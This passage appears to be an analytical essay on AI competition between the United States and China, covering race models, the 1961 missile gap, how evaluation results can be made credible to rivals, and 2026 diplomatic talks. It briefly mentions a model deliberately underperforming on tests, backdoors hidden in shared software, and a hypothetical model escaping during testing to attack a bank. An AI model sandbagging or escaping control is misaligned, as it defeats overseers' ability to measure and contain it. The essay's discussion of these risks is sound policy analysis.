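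In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, publishing both capabilities lowers the average risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. The harm from openness is limited, however, because the risks with and without disclosure converge again, at about 49%, as m grows without limit. The argument against openness is therefore weaker in this example than the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests.

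In the model, disclosure tends to lower total risk when luck still plays a large part in who wins, and this is the conclusion that matters for policy. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate this condition with the early stages of a technology and cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, American and British officials knew roughly what they needed and how long it would take, and secrecy and spending had increased. The example fits the model, but the war had also grown much larger by then, which could explain both increases just as well.

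Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, meaning how much a small lead is worth. A benchmark score may help estimate a company's capability, but it can't show the value of a lead. The race is highly decisive if being a month ahead brings a lasting advantage, but not if rivals can copy the leader's methods within weeks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing its own version of the technology. Each state then gains less from its own precautions, because its rival may cause a disaster anyway, so both become less careful. This case seems closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at the same time. They also find that when one state has less to fear from a disaster, its rival also becomes less careful.

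### When the information is wrong

In both models, published capabilities are accurate. Combining them with false beliefs shows what an exaggerated test result could do.

In a highly decisive race with enmity 0.5, state A might have a capability of 1.5 and state B 0.5. If A knows this, it takes full precautions and wins safely. But if A believes an inflated score that puts B at 1.4, it thinks its lead is only 0.1, cuts its safety level to 0.2, and wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

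A larger exaggeration would do less damage here. If A thought that B had reached 2.5, it would consider itself hopelessly behind and choose a safety level of 1 − e, or 0.5. A would still win, with a 50% chance of disaster. The most dangerous mistake in this example is to think a weak rival has nearly caught up. At maximum enmity, thinking the rival is far ahead is just as bad or worse, because a state that believes it is behind takes no precautions.

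In the model, underestimating a rival reduces risk-taking. If states A and B both have a capability of 1.5 but A thinks B is far behind, A takes full precautions. B can then win by being only slightly less careful, so a disaster is unlikely. A company that hides a strong result could therefore improve its chances of winning and make the race safer, though regulators would lose the warning they need. The model does not cover what happens when A learns B's true capability.

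### A lag before rivals can see

Companies can adjust their speed many times and react to each other's earlier choices. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether this lets two firms slow down together without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between zero and a maximum. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

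Firms can hold each other to the safe pace if each threatens to race forever once it sees the other go faster. The threat works less well if a firm's newest models stay hidden until release, because the firm can start racing in secret. Its head start equals the time its models stay hidden multiplied by the difference between the maximum speed and the safe speed, and it keeps that lead even after the other firm responds.

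Some invented numbers show how much the lag matters. Let a year of development at full speed raise a firm's profits by 82% and lower its rival's by 33%. Let firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and let safety research advance at half the maximum speed. Fudenberg and Koh's equations then give the longest lag at which the firms can keep to the safe pace:

| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the safe pace | Longest lag that still allows cooperation |
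|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None, since both firms race |
| 0.12 (an 11% chance in a year) | 6 months |
| 0.15 (a 14% chance) | 15 months |
| 0.20 (an 18% chance) | 35 months |
| 0.30 or more | Any lag |

The lag therefore matters only when the danger is moderate. If firms see little danger, they race even when they can watch each other closely, and if the danger is great enough, each slows down out of self-interest. Even when cooperation is possible, a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

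The lag in AI can last months, as it did for the internal Anthropic models that METR examined. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that giving evaluators access to a company's unreleased models could shorten the lag, which is one argument for arrangements like METR's at Anthropic.

In the model, each firm sees exactly how capable the other is once the lag is over, but real test results contain errors. If firms threatened to race forever after any violation, an inflated benchmark score could look like cheating and end the cooperation by mistake. A sensible version of the threat would have to tolerate small discrepancies, which would also let firms cheat a little. The firms in the model also know exactly where the safe level lies, while real companies disagree about that.

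### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other in an online game. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, every round had a 20% chance of being the last.

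The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

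| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a 90% risk than at 60%, but the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their other prediction, that people who like gambling would play Unsafe more often, also failed. Players chose Unsafe more often at 10% than at the higher risks, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups.

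They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.3 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. This may be partly because some pairs were more reckless throughout. In an analysis that allows for these differences, players who had just chosen Safe had only 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe after an opponent did, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

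The finding in the title is even weaker. Being a step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That result depended on whether the analysis included players' first-round choices (p = 0.048 with them and 0.11 without). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Averaged over all situations, falling behind did not make players clearly more reckless.

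The experiment supports the idea that one competitor's recklessness encourages another's, but it is much weaker evidence about how governments behave. Each player made a simple choice alone, for a £2 prize, and a setback hurt nobody else. A government has to deal with rival agencies, allies and voters, and an AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the race. Every player also had a competitor, so the results can't show how careful people would have been without one.

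Most importantly for published evaluations, players saw their opponent's true position after every round, so Fernández Domingos and Han could measure how players responded to a real gap but not to a mistaken belief about one. A follow-up could give some players an estimate of their opponent's progress, tell them it is noisy, and test whether high estimates make them more reckless.

### The missile gap

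The best-documented case of a mistaken belief in a capability gap began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear weapon to the United States. It launched the satellite Sputnik in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In November the Gaither Report, a study for President Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap. If the gap was real, a Soviet attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground.

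American agencies agreed that the Soviet Union was building missiles but disagreed about how many. The State Department's historians have published many of the secret estimates, including the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, from August 1960, and the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), from September 1961. The forecasts for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The table shows estimates of Soviet ICBMs ready on launchers:

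| Estimate | CIA or joint figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 1960 forecast for mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961, for the present | 10–25 | Same | About 50 |
| September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 | 75–125 | Same | About 250 |

The Soviet Union probably had four intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, later wrote that there were four, all at one site, Plesetsk, while the United States had about forty. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) dates the discovery of the low count to an intelligence estimate of June 1961, but that is too early, because the June estimate still gave 50 to 100 launchers. A later memorandum published by the Office of the Historian called that figure "probably too high". The September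 estimate is consistent with Ellsberg's number, since its low end allows for a few launchers at the test range and one operational base, perhaps Plesetsk.

If the number was four, the CIA's forecast of 150 was nearly forty times too high. Even the Army and Navy, the most sceptical agencies, forecast twelve times too many.

### Why the estimates were so high

Analysts had little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The CIA (1961) explained in a June annex that analysts could estimate bomber numbers from good information about production and military units, but for missiles they relied much more on indirect evidence and their knowledge of Soviet military thinking. As of August 1960, they had not positively identified any operational launch sites apart from the known test range.

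Analysts filled this gap partly by asking what the Soviet Union would want. It had strong reasons to build a large force, so they calculated how many missiles it would need to destroy American bomber bases. They admitted that the answers varied too much to reliably indicate Soviet plans, but still used Soviet strategy and incentives to judge the likely size of the force. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

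Failing to find launch sites was weak evidence as long as analysts could see little of the country. If there were ten hidden bases and photographs covered a random tenth of the places where they might be, there would be a 35% chance of missing all ten. If the photographs covered half of those places, the chance would fall to one in a thousand. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely areas, so they could draw much stronger conclusions from the small number of sites they found.

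The published September estimate blacks out the source of the new evidence, but historians generally credit photographs from America's Corona spy satellites. Gresham writes in Warfare History Network that the estimate also used material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

American analysts had judged Soviet capability roughly correctly but misjudged what the Soviet Union would choose to build. In September, the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but too cumbersome, and to work on a better design. Estimates of this kind have to combine evidence about capability with a guess about intentions, because a country can have the technology for a large force without building one.

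### Who gained from the high numbers

The US Air Force, which would operate most of the missiles built in response, gave the highest estimates. Gresham reports that the head of its Strategic Air Command pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower estimates. This pattern suggests that each service's interests affected its judgement, but the Air Force also had an honest reason to worry, since its bomber bases were the likely targets.

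John F. Kennedy used the missile gap to attack the Republicans before winning the presidency in 1960. It is still unclear whether he believed the gap existed. Khrushchev gained prestige from a missile force he didn't have, and hoped that if America felt weak, it would give in to Soviet demands.

His bluff led the United States to build more missiles instead of making concessions, and the country had over 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an example of their private information case, because the Americans believed they were behind and took risks to catch up. The match is imperfect because states in that case are uncertain about a rival but right on average, whereas the American estimates were far too high. The American response is closer to the example of an exaggerated score that makes the leader think it is losing.

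The history also gives stronger evidence that fear sped up development than that it reduced safety. The models are about a technology that may cause a disaster when its builder first uses it, whereas the main danger from ICBMs was nuclear war, including the danger that a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning. Building ICBMs sooner brought that danger forward, but that isn't the same as skipping safety tests.

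### What happened after the correction

The theory predicts that two states will compete less once they learn they are far apart in capability. On 21 October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech that let Moscow know the Americans had discovered how few missiles the Soviets had. But the United States continued its build-up, and the Soviet Union did not accept its weakness.

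Belfield suggests that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, led to the largest nuclear test in history nine days later, and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The link to the test is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the test four days before the speech. But the Soviet build-up that followed is not in dispute. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low because forecasters did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the United States.

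This result counts against applying the simple models to long rivalries. In those models a state's capability is fixed and the race happens once, so a state that is far behind does best to give up. But the Soviet Union could respond to bad news by investing more and trying again. A government that publishes proof of a large lead should therefore expect its rival to be calmer only if catching up looks impossible or not worthwhile.

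States sometimes underestimate a rival's strength. American officials had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take a decade, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the war. Belfield gives several examples of overestimates. In the mid-1950s, American estimates put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, but the Soviet Union had only 30 of its M-4 bombers in 1956. Readers of his essay objected that he had chosen cases that fitted his warning. He replied that he meant them as cautionary tales and was not claiming that exaggeration is more common.

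Another reader thought it was reasonable to prepare for the worst when the rival might be Nazi Germany. Belfield agreed that American scientists were probably right to start work on an atomic bomb, given what they knew. He was more troubled that almost nobody left the project after learning in 1944 that Germany had no serious programme. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned for that reason. A project started because of a mistaken belief acquires staff, budgets and supporters that may keep it going after the mistake is discovered.

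### Jervis on how states misread each other

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how officials misread rivals. He argued that even honest and intelligent officials do so in predictable ways.

People interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. Jervis did not consider this irrational in itself, since nobody could make sense of the world without prior beliefs. The danger is that officials treat new evidence as independent support for a view they used to interpret it. In 1960, an analyst who was sure that Moscow wanted hundreds of missiles could take the absence of visible launch sites as a sign of good concealment, while one who doubted it could conclude that there were few missiles.

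Beliefs about a rival's intentions can survive a change in estimates of its capability. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet launchers to 10–25, but still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. The Soviet Union did build a large force later in the decade, so keeping a belief after contrary evidence is not necessarily a mistake.

Jervis also argued that people see a rival's behaviour as more planned and unified than it is. They notice the result but not the quarrels, accidents and technical problems behind it. American analysts thought a good deal about what a careful Soviet planner would need, but the size of the Soviet force depended heavily on an awkward rocket.

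Governments also err when they assume that others know their intentions are peaceful. A government that arms to protect itself may then mistake a rival's defensive response for proof of aggression. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to become safer makes the other feel less safe. It is hardest to escape when the same weapon serves for attack and defence, because neither side can show its purpose by what it builds. China faced the same problem with Mythos.

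### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI most resembles the missile gap where outsiders have to guess at what they can't see. Chinese readers can't test the strongest American models, and Americans have to infer what Chinese companies hold back and what the Chinese government wants. As in 1960, it is tempting to assume that a rival is doing whatever a determined rival would do.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* adds that software may be harder to verify than traditional weapons. It cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warned that a country can easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to waste money chasing it. The article also gives America's lead in chips, research and talent as a reason not to panic about China. Chinese companies still released models only months behind the American ones, so scepticism about a rival's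 capability can also go too far.

The comparison with Soviet missiles is weaker for open-weight models, because outsiders can test them directly. American intelligence took about four years to correct its estimates of Soviet missiles. British and American testers could examine Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week of its launch, so Washington did not have to rely on Moonshot's claims about the model.

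AI results also go out of date much faster. The 1961 forecasts assumed that building a missile base would take at least 18 months, so good photographs stayed useful for a long time. At their recent pace, the time horizons METR measures would double five times in 18 months, a more than thirtyfold increase. An accurate evaluation of a rival can therefore become misleading before a government has finished responding to it.

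Missiles are also easier to add up than AI abilities. Analysts who disagreed about the size of the Soviet force at least agreed on what they were counting. An AI model, however, can be nearly level with its rivals in web design and months behind in hacking. A dispute about an "AI gap" may therefore continue even after everyone accepts the test results, because the results can't settle which abilities matter.

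The United States began its missile build-up when the Soviet Union was not yet racing. Leading AI companies, by contrast, openly compete with one another and have changed release dates in response to rivals' results. They may misjudge the size of a lead or a competitor's next move, but they are right that they are in a race. Better information about China would not remove the pressure that American companies put on each other.

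## What makes a result believable to a rival

On 26 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, President Trump told reporters that the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him adding that some people say two years. Most estimates from published tests that autumn were well under a year. Trump may have had unreleased American models in mind. But a Chinese official had little reason to change any estimate, because a president with a two-month lead would probably have said the same thing.

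In *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* (Schneider and Chow, 2026), Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, says that Chinese officials treat what they hear in meetings as data about the United States, even though the two sides hardly trust each other. They can learn more from a statement if the speaker would not have made it had it been false.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

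In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make its statements more believable. It can sink costs, which means spending money up front that it can't recover, for example to mobilise troops. It can also tie its hands, which means arranging to be penalised later if it doesn't do what it said, for example because voters would punish a leader who backed down.

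Fearon was writing about threats and promises, while an evaluation reports facts. The idea of tied hands still applies if the later penalty falls on anyone who turns out to have misreported. Let b be what a company gains when people believe a false claim, L what it loses if someone exposes the claim, and q the chance of exposure. Lying doesn't pay if

q × L > b

If a false claim is worth $50 million to a company and exposure would cost it $500 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 10% for lying to lose money on average. The threat of exposure costs an honest company nothing unless someone wrongly accuses it. A sunk cost falls on honest companies too, because a company pays it whether or not its claim is true. It helps readers tell honest companies from liars only if liars pay more for the same act or gain less from it.

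### Which acts pass the test

Releasing a model's weights is the most convincing way to show what the model can do, mainly because rivals can then run it themselves. The developer also permanently gives up exclusive control of the model, but rivals don't need to infer anything from that sacrifice when they can test the model directly. The release shows nothing about models the developer hasn't released. Outsiders can test Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, but Moonshot kept the similar version that scored 90.5% on the company's hacking benchmark, so outsiders have to take that number on trust.

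Giving outside evaluators access makes a company's results more believable, because a company with an embarrassing result to hide risks much more by letting METR examine its internal data than a company without one. Once the arrangement is public, ending it would also look suspicious, so the company can't easily back out. But Anthropic agreed to the arrangement voluntarily and redacted most of the key evidence in METR's first report. A reader in Beijing also has to decide whether to trust an evaluator from California.

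A publisher's reputation makes a result more believable when a false claim would probably be caught and would damage the publisher. The chance of being caught is fairly high for CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores, because the ARC Prize Foundation publishes its own, but low for PortBench, which only CAISI can run. Penalties also vary. Investors can sue an American company that misleads them, but few American voters would punish a commerce secretary for exaggerating how far behind China is. CAISI's testers have a professional reputation to lose, so Beijing has reason to give more weight to their tables than to Lutnick's summaries of them.

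Delaying a release for safety is convincing only if outsiders know that the model was ready. A developer that holds back a finished model might lose $1 billion in sales, but a developer whose model isn't finished can make the same announcement and lose nothing. Outsiders knew that Mythos Preview was ready because UK AISI and the Glasswing partners had used it. Even so, the delay was better evidence that Anthropic considered the model dangerous than that the US government wouldn't use it against China.

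### Making a test checkable

Testers can raise the chance of exposure by making their work easier to check. One way is to commit to the tests in advance, as CAISI says it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Suppose two models are equally good and each of 18 benchmarks is equally likely to favour either one. A tester that runs all 18 and leaves out the ones its own side loses can report nine wins out of nine about 59% of the time. If the tester has to name nine benchmarks first, the chance of winning all nine falls to 1 in 512.

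A rival will want to see the tester's commitment to a set of tests when the tester makes it, since anyone can claim afterwards to have made one. The tester can do this without revealing the tasks by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file that contains them. If the tester later releases the tasks, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed them. A rival can still doubt that the tester chose the tests fairly, because a government could commit in advance to nine benchmarks on which it expects its own models to win.

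Held-out tasks prevent contamination, but the country being judged can't check whether the tasks and the scoring are fair. The tester could let the rival's experts inspect a random sample and then retire those tasks. If 20 of 100 tasks were unfair, a random sample of ten would include at least one unfair task about 90% of the time. But each inspection uses up tasks that may have been expensive to build, and the experts would have to agree on what counts as unfair.

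Full transcripts record everything a model wrote, every command it ran and every reply it received. Readers can see whether a success came from skill or from a loophole in the scoring, and whether a failure came from a refusal, a broken tool or running out of budget. Someone who doubts the tester's honesty will still wonder whether the tester left out some attempts. They can rerun the tasks if the model is open-weight, but have to rely on the tester's word if it is closed. Publishing transcripts also reveals held-out tasks, and a transcript of a successful attack can serve as instructions. American developers would also object, because records of their models solving hard problems are what a rival needs for distillation.

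An easier check is to reproduce the developer's own result first, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond. This helps show that the testers didn't run the model badly, and DeepSeek could hardly dispute a number it had published itself. But a model that has memorised the answers will get the same inflated score whoever tests it. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, also uses little of the agent software that programming and hacking results depend on. Reproducing one of the developer's agent scores would be harder but would remove more of the doubt.

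Testing by institutes from more than one country makes it less likely that a single government has slanted the result. Britain and the United States jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and Kimi K3's hacking ability in 2026. Suppose a Chinese reader thinks each country's institute has a 20% chance of publishing a slanted result. If the institutes act independently, the chance that both slant their results is 4%, but if the two allies would only do it together, the chance is still 20% and the second institute adds no assurance. An institute from a country outside the American alliance would add more assurance, and a Chinese institute running the same tests at the same time would add the most.

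For an open-weight model, these checks together could leave a rival little to dispute except the choice of tests. They help much less with a closed American model, because Chinese testers can't rerun any of the tests without access to it.

### What sharing costs

The details that would convince a rival are often the ones testers least want to reveal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

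Evaluation methods carry the second danger because elicitation improves a model's performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A tester who explains how they got a model to break into a network may therefore teach others to do the same. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress towards it.

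Even a bare result can help a rival. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could point a competitor towards research it hadn't considered promising. The paper is about what the British and American institutes should share with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in 2024 under American leadership and did not have China as a founding member. The network's participants agreed to exchange research findings, results and testing tools "as appropriate".

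Thurnherr sorts the information into three groups:

| What to do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Detailed testing methods, early research, forecasts, results passed on after a model's release |
| Don't share with the network for now | Results passed on before a release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

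One reason for the caution is that companies may stop cooperating with an institute that passes their secrets to foreign partners. An institute that can't compel companies to hand over information would then have less to share with anyone. CAISI faces this risk because it depends on voluntary access. An AI company would have even more reason to withdraw if the foreign partner were Chinese.

The table also shows that a rival would learn little under this scheme. Someone in Beijing who wants to know what American companies are holding back would need the information in the last row, which Thurnherr wouldn't give even to friendly institutes as a group. The items in the first row would help the two countries understand each other's tests but wouldn't reveal any scores.

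Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held to adapt confidence-building measures, a Cold War idea, to AI. These are usually modest, voluntary steps, such as inviting a rival's observers to a military exercise so that they don't mistake it for an attack. The workshop's list includes crisis hotlines, incident reports, system cards, joint attempts to break a model's safeguards, and shared evaluations.

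Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states dislike agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities. They argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so states can share the former and keep the latter private. Bucknall and colleagues point to cases where the two overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful. The overlap is hard to avoid in capability evaluations because a thorough test has to bring out the model's best performance. Safety and performance are easier to separate when states share test software and definitions.

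In a few cases, a leader has shared safety technology with its main enemy. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to the early devices being simple enough to describe without giving away anything about American weapons. A developer can rarely explain the method behind a strong hacking score without giving away sensitive information.

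### Why absence is harder to prove

A developer needs to present only one flaw to prove that its model can find a flaw in a web browser. It can publish a hash of the flaw's description on the day of discovery and release the description after the browser's makers have fixed the problem. Mathematical results are even easier to verify, because a computer can check a proof no matter who wrote it. When an unreleased American model helps prove a famous conjecture, Chinese mathematicians can verify the proof without trusting anyone, although they can't tell from it how much people helped.

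A developer that wants to prove its model can't find such flaws has no comparable evidence to offer. A rival who sees the model fail still has to rule out weak elicitation, concealment by the developer and deliberate underperformance by the model. The developer could let the rival run its own tests, but that would mean handing over the model.

Proving that no stronger model exists is harder still, since it requires searching everything a company or country owns. Finding a hidden model is nearly hopeless because even Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fit on a portable hard drive. Inspectors would do better to look for the chips that trained it, because the large data centres that house them are hard to hide. Satellite photographs can show where a data centre is, but they can't show what its chips are calculating.

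Even a nearly complete account of chip use can leave enough time unexplained to train a secret model. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors confirm how the chips were used for 95% of the year. The remaining 5% equals 5,000 chips running all year, or about 44 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3, so on similar chips the unexplained time would be enough to repeat that run about 15 times. Inspectors could still rule out a secret model much larger than the known ones, which may be what a government most wants to know, but not a small model with one dangerous skill.

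### Proposals for verification

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation. An evaluator looks for something new about a model, such as what data its developer trained it on. A verifier starts with a claim, for example that the developer trained it on a particular dataset, and tries to confirm or refute it. They judge verification research a safer subject for rivals than evaluation itself, because it can deal with facts that both sides already know. They also rate shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, as relatively low-risk. They compared only the risks and left the benefits of each subject for later work. Thurnherr reached similar conclusions about what is safe to share but is one of Bucknall's co-authors, so the two papers aren't independent support for each other.

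One proposal is the verifiable audit, which would let outsiders confirm that a reported result is accurate. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove this without revealing the model. If they succeed, Beijing could check that a specific American model got its reported score on a given test. It would still have to judge whether the test was any good, whether the tester had tried hard enough, and whether the company had a better model elsewhere.

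Other proposals would verify how much computing power a developer used, either with special features in the chips or with inspections of data centres. Bucknall and colleagues say the hardware methods are at an early stage and would have to withstand physical tampering. Inspectors might see more than they should, such as a data centre's security systems. A third approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. It has worked for some ordinary software but is far from ready for language models.

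When rivals build a verification tool together, either could hide a flaw in it that would let them fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. That should help with software, but finished chips are harder to inspect.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, shows one way to limit what inspectors learn. The planes carried only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country could inspect them before the flight. A similar arrangement for AI might let the tested country examine the testing software first and then release only an agreed fact, such as whether a model passed a threshold. Such a coarse result reveals less about methods, but it also gives a suspicious reader less to check.

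### What the US–China talks produced

The United States and China held their first dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. An offer to cooperate is easy to make, so a rival can doubt it as readily as a boast. On 16 September, Axios reported that the United States was willing to discuss "shared risks" with China that weekend.

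The summit set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese one. The two texts are almost identical, but the White House uses "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI". Neither mentions testing models or exchanging results. Trump said afterwards that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up".

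A week later, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Washington was preparing a proposal, so the two sides probably had not yet settled how notification would work. The nearest thing to an agreement on testing came on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Thurnherr's scheme puts general standards of this kind in the safest group, but not detailed methods, and it puts results from unreleased models in the most sensitive group.

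Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He objected to rules that would control or stifle AI. That need not rule out a bilateral exchange about tests, but it makes binding inspections unlikely while he is president.

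An incident channel could be useful even though false messages are as easy to send as true ones. If an American model escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese bank, both governments would want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing would have some reason to believe a prompt warning, especially one with technical details that helped the bank stop the model. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The channel's credibility will therefore depend on a record of accurate reports about smaller incidents. To build that record, the two countries need to agree on what counts as an incident.

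Such channels have failed before. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023 but made little use of it. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication, and the American side gave no details of any agreement.
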